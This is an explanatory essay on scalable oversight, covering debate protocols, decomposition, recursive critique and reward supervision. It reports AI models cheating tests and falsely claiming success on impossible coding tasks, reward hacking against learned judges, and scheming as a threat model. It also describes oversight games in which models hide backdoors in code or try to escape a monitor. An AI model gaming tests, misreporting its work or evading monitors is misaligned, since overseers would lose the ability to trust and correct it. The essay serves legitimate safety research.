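Theorists have looked for debate rules that let an honest system win without having to find one false step among many correct ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the false step however long it took. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead assumed debaters with realistic limits on computing power.

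Their protocol assumes that a debater can write out its complete reasoning in steps that people could judge. For example, one model might write a long legal contract with a full justification of every passage. The other model disputes a step in the justification, and a person rules on that step. Under this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater can win without much more computation than it needs to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the contract is.

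An obfuscated argument fails under this protocol because every step is written down, so the honest debater can read them all and point to the false one. But writing down every step may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for a model may be far too long to write out in a form that people can judge. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could show a judge small parts of such an argument without ever writing the rest, but this protocol doesn't allow that.

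### Doubting a step without finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to splitting arguments but gives the second debater an easier job. The *prover* splits a claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* only has to say how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

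In the 1,024-step example, the estimator can doubt the steps without knowing which one is false. To win, the prover has to show that a particular doubt is misplaced, but she doesn't know where the false step is either, so the estimator wins.

The protocol's main assumption is that an honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in how likely the subclaims are. The proof then gives two guarantees. An honest prover with a stable argument can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly and had an error in its main theorem, which three researchers found and fixed.)

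So the protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true. A proof that needs all 1,024 steps to hold is unstable, because a little doubt about each step adds up to a lot of doubt about the conclusion. A claim with many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, because it can still hold if a few pieces turn out to be wrong. For example, to support a large change to a program, the prover might supply many tests, none of which is convincing alone.

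Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Her original problem was telling honest long arguments from dishonest ones, and anyone could already avoid being fooled by refusing to trust either kind. That seems right, although the protocol adds a precise condition under which an honest argument can win. We still don't know how often important questions have stable arguments. The estimator also has to be about as capable as the prover, since a much stronger prover might see errors in the estimates that the estimator can't.

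### Checking a single model

Debate also needs one of the two models to argue for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study what a checker can do with only one model, which might be lying. In general, the checker can do very little. Other theorists had already proved that no such method works for every task that relies on human judgement, because the conclusion may depend on every judgement being right, and then the checker has to check them all.

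Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the task is *robust*, meaning that its result would stay the same if a small share of the judgements were wrong. One of their protocols works as follows:

1. The model lists every judgement it relied on and sends the checker a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that it can't change the list later.
2. It proves, by standard cryptographic methods, that its conclusion follows from the judgements on the list.
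3. The checker picks some of the judgements at random and compares them with what a person says.

Suppose the result can be false only if more than 1% of the judgements are wrong. The protocol then uses 200 random checks, however long the list is. These would miss all the wrong judgements about 13% of the time, and more checks lower that chance quickly. But the 1,024-step argument isn't robust, since one false step is enough to ruin it. The same formula would give more than 2,000 checks, so the checker might as well read the whole argument.

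Chen and colleagues have a second protocol for cases where the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a kind of algebraic formula. Any mistake in the model's list then shows up almost everywhere, so the checker only has to check one answer. This could work for a database, which people can convert into that form, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to follow such a formula.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, by Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), reduces the work of checking robust tasks by letting the checker save a model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because it has no record of that question. Barnes and Christiano had proposed a similar rule for debates between models, which would let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. They couldn't use it in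 their own debates because the debaters were people, who can't be copied. With the paper's procedure, even a model with unlimited computing power can get a false result accepted at most a third of the time, and repeating the procedure lowers that figure. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, as many AI agents now can.

Both single-model papers assume that the checker has a full description of how to do the task and only lacks the time to do it. Chen and colleagues say that tasks people don't know how to do remain an open problem. So these protocols might help a reviewer who is short of time, but not one who doesn't know how to split the task.

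### What people have tried with language models

All of these guarantees are proofs about idealised computations, in which a task is a fixed procedure that sometimes uses a human judgement. The experiments are much more limited. Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on pictures of handwritten digits, with an image classifier in place of the human judge. The task was to take a majority vote over the classifier's verdicts on up to 67 million partial views of a picture, and the checker needed only about 76 of those verdicts. A more robust task than a majority vote over millions of random samples would be hard to find, so the experiment shows that the protocol runs and saves work, but not that real oversight tasks are robust. Prover-estimator debate was published without a training experiment, and its developers called designing one the biggest practical question.

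*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) includes language models and drops the assumption that people always check correctly. Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also gives a person another chance to reject a true claim. If people get each check right 99% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 13% chance of surviving 200 checks.

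Zhang and colleagues then had one language model question another about its answers to hard science and general-knowledge problems. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the other model was told to defend wrong answers, and the questioner rejected most of them. No people took part. None of the guarantees applied, because nobody knew how likely the questioner was to miss an error.

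### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if the protocols worked perfectly with language models, most of them would only guarantee the answer that human judgement supports. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a protocol can reproduce their mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such consistent mistakes are likely in alignment research, which Leike hoped to supervise with decomposition.

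Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents study whether the next generation of agents is *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. People or agents then combine the results into one estimate of the risk. The researchers assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, but argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong.

The main example is ten papers that each find evidence against scheming. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the new model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that a scheming model would pass half the time and any other model would always pass, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the assessor's estimate that the model is scheming should fall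 to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave. The theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a scheming model would pass every test. The risk is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher, and another ten papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Every paper may report its results correctly, so a checker who reads them one at a time would approve them all. The school-start review had the same problem with its ten claims from a single data set, but the reviewer could fix it by showing the citations to the section checkers. Here the assessor may not know that the papers share an assumption, or that the assumption is open to doubt.

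Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of shared errors. Agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers tend to share biases, and research in one field often uses the same methods. These errors may be hard to detect by comparing papers two at a time, because a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them seem related. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out becomes unreliable at once.

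This is a problem for the protocols too. Prover-estimator debate gets stable arguments from independent evidence, and Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but neither helps much if everyone makes the same mistake.

### Mistakes that reviewers cannot see

Individual papers may also be wrong in ways that nobody notices. Much alignment research depends on what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people consistently misjudge. For example, someone has to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model trained to misbehave apply to a powerful model. That question still requires judgment when an overseer makes it a separate subtask. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often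 that is true.

Errors in AI-written research will probably be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, and the model taking the test would know from the filename that it was being tested.

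Recent models provide some evidence that errors can hide among correct-looking pieces, though mostly from errors that people can still catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Nobody has measured how strongly the hidden errors in AI-written research are correlated, so although the argument shows there is a risk, its size is unknown.

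Human researchers share assumptions too. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on that kind of correction, because the decisive experiment might be the release of a dangerous model. This is their strongest reason for treating alignment differently from other sciences, but it applies less to weak models, which researchers can release, observe and withdraw.

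An assessor could reduce the problem by relying on a few key papers, since fewer papers have fewer hidden connections. But if an agent chooses the papers, the assessor has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to develop oversight methods that account for shared errors, and to test them on questions that only experts can answer. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. Both tests depend on someone knowing the right answer, so neither can cover errors that the experts share.

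## How decomposition depends on scale

Errors are harder to find in longer arguments, but length is only one concern people have when they ask whether decomposition will scale. They may be asking whether it gets easier as models improve, whether it still works with a very large number of parts, or whether a weak overseer can use it to supervise a much stronger system. They may also suspect that scale makes deliberate splitting pointless, because large models learn to solve hard problems without it. The evidence on these questions is mixed.

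### Whether models can do the splitting

Early models could not split a task sensibly or make good use of the parts, so researchers mostly tested decomposition with people or on toy problems. Ought made an early attempt to automate decomposition in 2019, with a system built around GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, for questions such as which of Ernest Rutherford's schools is the newest. The system wrote subquestions, searched Google for the answers and combined them. It correctly answered about 30% of a public set of such questions.

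EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a cleaner test on GPT-3. In one task, the model had to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, after seeing ten examples with either the answer alone or every intermediate line. In a second task, each function depended on several copies of another function, so every extra level multiplied the number of subquestions. GPT-3 had to list the values it needed and then combine them.

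| Levels | Nested sums, in steps | Nested sums, directly | Branching functions, split | Branching functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting made GPT-3 at least four times as accurate, and not just because writing out steps gives a model more computation. When the researchers padded the direct questions with blank tokens to the same length, accuracy fell slightly. But accuracy on the nested sums also roughly halved with each extra level, and it fell faster on the branching functions. (The branching figures may be a little too low, since a sample prompt that EleutherAI published gives the value of a function as 5 and then uses 44.)

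Splitting didn't help GPT-3 with multiple-choice word problems. It scored 21% to 22%, and guessing would have scored 20%. The steps often required a relation such as distance equals speed times time, which the worked solutions left out. A model can't benefit from a split if the leaf tasks are still too hard for it.

Models have since become much better at both parts of the job. Yang and colleagues describe many methods in which a model divides a problem as it goes. In a common mixed arrangement, people set the main stages, such as searching before answering, and the model turns each stage into further queries. Models trained by reinforcement learning still often write far more steps than they need.

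A model that can split a problem well enough to solve it may still split it badly for an overseer, as GPT-5-mini did with the conversation about gardening. A stronger model might well have included the question of whether the AI system was behaving suspiciously, but overseers would still need a way to notice when that question was missing.

As models improve, they can also do a task in fewer pieces, so the tree for producing a book summary gets shallower. The tree for judging the summary gets shallower only if models take over the judging too, because a person can check about as much in ten minutes now as in 2018.

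### What more pieces cost

Suppose every task splits into b subtasks and the splitting stops after d levels. The tree has bᵈ leaves, and the total number of tasks in it is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ = (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (b − 1)

If each task splits into five subtasks, a tree with four levels of splitting has 625 leaves and 781 tasks in total. At five minutes per task, one person would need 65 hours to complete it. With eight levels there are 488,281 tasks, or about 20 years of full-time work. Enough people working in parallel could finish quickly, but all 20 years of work would still have to be paid for.

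Debate and iterated amplification avoid most of this work, because a debate follows a single branch and an overseer in iterated amplification works on only one layer at a time. This requires trusting the opponent's choice of branch in debate, and what the model learned earlier in amplification.

Errors also grow with the number of pieces. If each leaf verdict is wrong with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n verdicts are right is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the literature review with 40 claims, an error rate of 2% gives 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. Now suppose three people check each claim and the reviewer takes the majority verdict. That verdict is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

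3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.12%

All 40 verdicts are then right about 95% of the time. The same calculation for larger trees, still with a 2% error rate, gives these chances that every leaf verdict is right:

| Leaves | One check each | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 95% | 99.7% | 99.98% |
| 625 | 0.0003% | 48% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 15,625 | about 0% | about 0% | 30% | 92% |

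So a tree with almost 400 times as many leaves needs only about twice as many checks per leaf to stay roughly as reliable. This is why some people are optimistic about very large trees.

The calculation breaks down if checkers make the same mistakes. If they always err on the same claims, three checks are no better than one, and the chance of 40 correct verdicts stays at 45%. If about half of each checker's errors are shared, a majority of three raises that chance only to 66%, and adding more checkers can't raise it above 67%. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about voting among a model's own answers, which assumes that the most common answer is usually right. In a large tree, the overlap between checkers' errors matters more than their error rate.

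### A million moves without a mistake

The most impressive result so far on scaling the number of pieces comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Earlier researchers had found that leading models, when asked for the full list of moves, mostly failed beyond five or six disks.

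The team's system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a model for every move. Each call gives the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. For each move, MAKER samples answers until one has k more votes than any other.

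If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer it might give instead, the chance of getting all s moves right is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, which is about the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers, accepting a move once it leads by one vote gives practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring three raises it to 99.9%. They required three, and MAKER made every move correctly.

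The necessary lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, s, so the total cost grows roughly as s ln s. Giving each call several moves at once would be much more expensive, because the voting only works if answers match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely do.

Even on such a uniform task, the errors were not entirely independent. A few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a model that had become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

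This is strong evidence that a task split into a huge number of pieces can still be completed correctly. But Towers of Hanoi is almost ideal for splitting. All the information a call needs fits in a short description of the disks, each move has one right answer, and all the moves are of the same kind. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle. They supplied both the strategy and the definition of a step because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not find one.

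Meyerson and colleagues have also started on the harder problem of finding out how to decompose a task. In preliminary experiments, they used some model calls to propose ways to split a task in two and others to vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication is very different from a research plan, because it has known decompositions and answers that anyone can check. They say it is an open question whether some important problems have no such split, or none that could be found with a realistic amount of computing.

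They argue that this approach could make AI safer, because small models that each see one step are easier to audit and have fewer chances to collude. That seems plausible for routine work. Harder work also needs a strategy, and if only a very capable model can devise it, that strategy is what people most need to check, because the small models could carry out a harmful plan without any of them misbehaving.

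### Supervising a stronger model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much less capable an overseer can be than the system it supervises, which is hard to judge from the number of pieces or the ability of the model. They had language models of different strengths play both roles in games where a *Guard* oversees and a *Houdini* tries to get past it.

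They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the Guard's score in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind in the game therefore wins one time in eleven. To measure each model's general ability, the team used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They expected skill to stay flat until a model understands the game, rise for a while, and level off once it plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game, which models played by writing programs, roughly followed that pattern.

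With those lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
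| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a fault that another model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate looks far better than the others, but it is less than two percentage points above the 50% a judge would get right by tossing a coin.

These estimates allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling use the same idea, and the games make it easier to see when it would help. Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent in some game, game skill rises point for point with general ability, and the system to be supervised is 1,200 points more able than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer would be 600 points behind and win 3% of the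 time. With six steps of 200 points each, every overseer is 400 points ahead and wins 91% of the time, so all six win about 56% of the time.

Nesting is a large improvement in that example, but it still fails almost half the time because every step has to succeed. Nesting also helps only if the game favours the overseer. If the opponent has the advantage at equal ability, each extra step is more likely to fail than not, and Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best.

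The games differ in which side benefits more from general ability. In Debate, judges improved with ability while debaters didn't, and overseers also gained more in Mafia and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more, but only because stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor, not because they were better at hiding it. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate presumably comes from extrapolating to stronger models than the team tested.

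I would not read these percentages as odds for a real system.

The models were only playing roles, Chatbot Arena partly measures what people like, and the calculation assumes that the links of a chain are independent. In Wargames, another model decided whether the AI had escaped. The overseers had no assistants and nobody split the task for them, so the results are closer to a baseline for decomposition to beat than to a test of it.

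### More layers of critique

OpenAI's published work on critiques stopped at one layer of help. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more layers make judging easier. Someone who struggles to check a proof might find it easier to check two critiques of the proof, and easier still to check critiques of those critiques. Each layer compares a pair of outputs from the layer below, so the method is closer to debate than to splitting a task into parts that all need answers.

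The first test had 32 graduates work on five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. On school mathematics, people who answered directly got 66% right. People who compared two answers got 83%, people who compared two critiques got 91%, and one more layer raised this to 94%. The participants took about the same time at each layer.

Much of that gain comes from the extra work in the lower layers, since a critique of critiques draws on two answers and two critiques. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with a majority vote among first-layer critiques that took about the same total effort. The second layer then added between zero and four points across the five exams, or at most two or three questions out of 64.

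The same people then judged answers and critiques from two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on exams where the models outscored them. On mathematics, people alone scored 44% and the larger version scored 63%. People scored 69% when they compared the model's answers and 70% when they compared its critiques. This is encouraging because the people improved on a model that was better than them at the task. However, a third layer lowered their score in three of the four combinations of model and exam, and a single answer is worth about 1.6 points.

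The researchers left out any question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Its answers vary on the remaining questions, so a judge comparing two answers will often have a correct one to pick. This selection excludes the cases where an overseer most needs help, when the model is consistently wrong.

Tests with models as the critics suggest that the results depend heavily on whether one of the answers being compared is right. When a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 compared a right answer with a wrong one, it reached the right answer 56% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it did so 1% of the time, and further layers of critique hardly helped. Most of the models in the study gained little or nothing from critiquing critiques. They are small by current standards, and newer models may do better, but a stack of critiques can't recover a correct answer that none of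 its layers has produced.

### Training on answers instead of steps

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence on whether large models need people to supervise the parts of their work. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome and process supervision on primary-school problems. One model learned from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated step-by-step solutions that people had written. When the same kind of reward model chose among their attempts, the first got 16.6% of the final answers wrong and the second got 14.8% wrong.

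Their reasoning differed much more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the outcome-trained model made a mistake in its reasoning 12.4% of the time, against 4.4% for the model that imitated people. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, and the 12.4% would be 2% if both had to object and 23% if only one did. Still, an overseer who looked only at the answers would have missed the difference.

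People didn't have to label every step to close most of the gap. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its scores matched people's judgements of the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels. A model trained using this reward model made reasoning errors 5.5% of the time. They warned that this might be specific to the data set. On simple problems, it may be easier to learn to recognise correct steps than to predict when incorrect steps will happen to give the right answer.

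*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a bigger advantage for process supervision on harder, competition-style problems. OpenAI had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model trained to predict these labels scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right, much like the calculation for the 40 claims. When the reward model picked the best of many attempts by a model based on GPT-4, its choices were correct for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

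The two reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, and process supervision still did better. But they used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Such training would have rewarded that model for writing bad steps that the reward model scored as good.

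*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the opposite approach. The R1-Zero model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, or ran the code against tests, and training favoured the solutions that did better than the average of the 16, with no feedback on the steps. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though newer models have since scored much higher. It also learned to check its work and try other approaches, so it was breaking up problems without anyone showing it how.

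DeepSeek tried step rewards early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step is correct. A model that judges steps also needs regular retraining and encourages reward hacking, where the model in training learns to get high scores from the judge instead of reasoning well.

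This is evidence against the idea that models need step-by-step supervision to become good at mathematics and code. It is much weaker evidence about tasks without an answer key. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that outcome rewards succeed because programs can verify the answers, and that such rewards may not be enough for subjective tasks like creative writing. A correct answer can also come from unsound reasoning, as the primary-school problems showed.

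DeepSeek went back to learned reward models for general questions. It trained one for helpfulness, on comparisons that another DeepSeek model had made, and one for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because more training against them risked reward hacking.

This is a problem for decomposition as well as its rivals, because recursive reward modelling also trains a model against a learned judge, on tasks where no program can check the answer. Help from assistants might make the judge more accurate, but DeepSeek's experience suggests it would have to stay accurate through a long training run in which a capable model could learn to exploit its mistakes.

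According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some researchers now use step rewards for agents. It is often unclear whether a single action was right, so they estimate its value from the eventual outcome. Others train the judge with formal verification tools instead of human labels. These methods need either an outcome that someone can assess or a step that a tool can prove correct, and a ministry deciding whether to trust a literature review may have neither.

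## The case for leaving decomposition to capabilities teams

Companies also want models that do well on work no program can grade, so they have their own reasons to develop decomposition. Christiano has described the core of this work as turning computing power into better intelligence without compromising alignment, which interests everyone. He thought it reasonable to ask whether alignment researchers need to work on decomposition and debate or should leave them to capabilities teams, though he favoured continuing the work.

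People who would leave decomposition to capabilities teams argue that companies will do the work anyway, that it speeds up dangerous progress, or that it can't show a system to be safe. Each can be true without the others, though the first two partly undermine each other. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a forum post in favour of closely related research, lists the first two among the objections to that research: that it isn't very neglected, looks a lot like commercial development, and might worsen the race between AI developers.

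### Companies will do it anyway

David Krueger, a machine-learning academic who co-wrote DeepMind's 2018 agenda on reward modelling, set out his doubts about scalable oversight in a forum post. One commenter replied with the replaceability argument, that companies will make superhuman training a top priority once the problem becomes tractable because any company that wants to maximise profit would be foolish not to. The commenter concluded that alignment researchers could work on something safer that nobody else will do. The one exception was superhuman supervision of specific matters of human value, such as wellbeing, which companies chasing general accuracy might not provide.

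A rough cost estimate supports the prediction. In another forum discussion, a commenter supposed that a company needs only 1,000 very good judgements to train a model on long documents, and has $2 million to spend on them. That is $2,000 per judgement, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. The commenter thought that anyone spending so long on one judgement would almost certainly use another model to help, which is the simplest form of recursive reward modelling. The company wouldn't need a safety team to suggest it. But the commenter doubted that anyone had yet started putting that much effort into each judgement.

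In 2026 the safety researcher Bronson Schoen applied the same reasoning to careers. Schoen advised the few safety-minded people inside an AI company to prioritize work that capabilities teams won't do anyway, and advised people thinking of joining one to ask whether they could do such work there. Schoen's example was reward hacking, which is increasingly a capabilities problem. Schoen expected companies to adjust the training environments and the visible behaviour until the problem seemed to go away, and wanted safety researchers to avoid doing the same. Schoen also thought companies might not have studied *inoculation prompting*, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to learn to do it unasked, if improving capabilities had been their only reason. A reader asked why they wouldn't have, which is a fair question because the technique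 also makes models more useful. It is hard to tell in advance which work capabilities teams would do anyway.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations to favour alignment work that reduces large risks by a lot relative to how much it makes AI more useful. Companies already have strong reasons to make AI more useful, so funding that work may only replace money they would have spent anyway. They have weaker reasons to reduce large risks, because competitors may overtake a company that spends too much on safety, progress on risk is harder to measure, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

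Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, checked where the companies' effort was going. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into one category. They also considered what a company would gain from each kind of research in reputation, in dealing with regulators and in more useful products. The five largest categories, with one of them tied for fifth place, were:

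| Research area | Papers | Commercial reasons to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Models become much more helpful, and offend users less |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 | Mostly indirect, through a better understanding of how to build models |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Companies can sell models for higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Companies can satisfy regulators and claim credibly that their models are safe |
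| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak, since some remedies would make agents less useful |

Decomposition belongs to the first category, which had 39% of the papers. That share seems to support leaving decomposition to companies, but the category also includes ordinary training from human feedback, training on a model's feedback, and debate. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use, because those would benefit them sooner and more reliably. They described debate and iterated amplification as too undeveloped to help with the systems companies were then selling. Companies may therefore neglect some of the work in the best-funded category.

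The figures are also out of date. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that may be misaligned, but by 2025 Google DeepMind's safety plan included monitoring such models and limiting their access. If an outside researcher had chosen that topic in 2024 because the count showed no papers on it, others would soon have been working on it too. The count also leaves out unpublished research.

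Another reason to leave much of the work to companies, according to Christiano, is that decomposition benefits a lot from scale. His main regret was working on it too early, with GPT-3. The arithmetic tests suggest it was too early, because GPT-3's accuracy roughly halved with each extra level of splitting. An outside researcher with weaker models may spend a year working around a weakness that the next model doesn't have. This reason is weaker now that outsiders can pay to use very capable models, though they usually can't train them.

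The weak point in the replaceability argument is the word "tractable". Companies will fund a method once it promises a better product reasonably soon, and for most of its history decomposition hasn't. If it does, the argument gives outsiders a good reason to stop working on it, but less reason to avoid the early work that might make it promising, unless that work is harmful.

### Better judges make more capable models

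Scalable oversight looks to Krueger mostly like capabilities research. A common example in its favour is an AI chief executive, whose decisions no human board could evaluate unaided. Krueger doesn't think anyone should be trying to build one. He would rather have developers make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can competently judge alone or with conventional tools, and have society broadly agree not to go further. Someone who shares that aim doesn't need a method for supervising an AI chief executive, and the main effect of such a method would be to make such an AI possible.

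This kind of side effect is called a *capabilities externality*, because other people bear the risk when research meant to make AI safer also makes it more capable. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have argued that safety researchers should keep such effects small. Guest and colleagues report that he and Mantas Mazeika want researchers to explain in detail how a project reduces risk and to let others criticise the explanation. The forum user Dan H objected that nobody had shown empirically that research on making models robust could have limited capabilities externalities. That puts the burden of proof on the safety researcher. Limited externalities would be hard to show for decomposition, because a more accurate judge of business plans is both a better safeguard and a better source of training data for models that write business plans.

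Guest and colleagues describe how making a model more useful could speed up the development of later ones. A more useful model earns more money, which its developer can spend on training the next one, and its success may draw other companies into the field. It also gives people more help with writing the software and preparing the data for its successors.

Better supervision can do harm even if it has no effect on the next model. Guest and colleagues describe a *dangerous valley*, in which a system is safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for its release to benefit society. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from a release, and its users would gain another $30 million. A serious failure would cost society $1 billion, of which the company would pay $50 million. The company releases the system if it thinks the chance of failure is below 20%, but society gains only if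 the chance is below 4%. If better oversight cuts the chance from 25% to 10%, the company releases a system it would have held back, and society loses $60 million on average. If oversight cuts the chance to 3%, society gains $10 million on average. So a method that only partly reduces the risk can be worse than none, at least until regulation or liability makes companies bear more of the cost.

The 2026 essay *What just happened?* argues that something like this has already happened to alignment research. Its author, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, blames people's past deference to the companies, including his own. He says researchers justified training from human feedback as a first step towards scalable oversight, but at all three leading companies it mainly served to turn language models into products.

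His most detailed example is WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing system. He remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up. That argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jeff Wu and William Saunders, who were lead authors on OpenAI's papers on book summaries and critiques. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as WebGPT without the web, because it kept the question-and-answer format and the training from human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. He calls ChatGPT's release one of the events that most accelerated AI.

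The essay also mentions OpenAI's finding that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those from a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's debate experiments, pointed out that this probably overstates the gain, since training had fitted the small model to its raters. Still, changing a model's size would rarely have made it that much more appealing to customers.

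This is useful testimony about how safety-minded people came to work on products, but it depends on one participant's memory and his reading of other people's motives. The author withdrew one criticism of Dario Amodei after seeing further evidence, and says he isn't confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His account is also mostly evidence about ordinary human feedback. In WebGPT and ChatGPT, people judged answers without a tree of subtasks, and he knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, neither of which got very far. If hardly anyone managed to train with decomposition, it can't have accelerated AI much.

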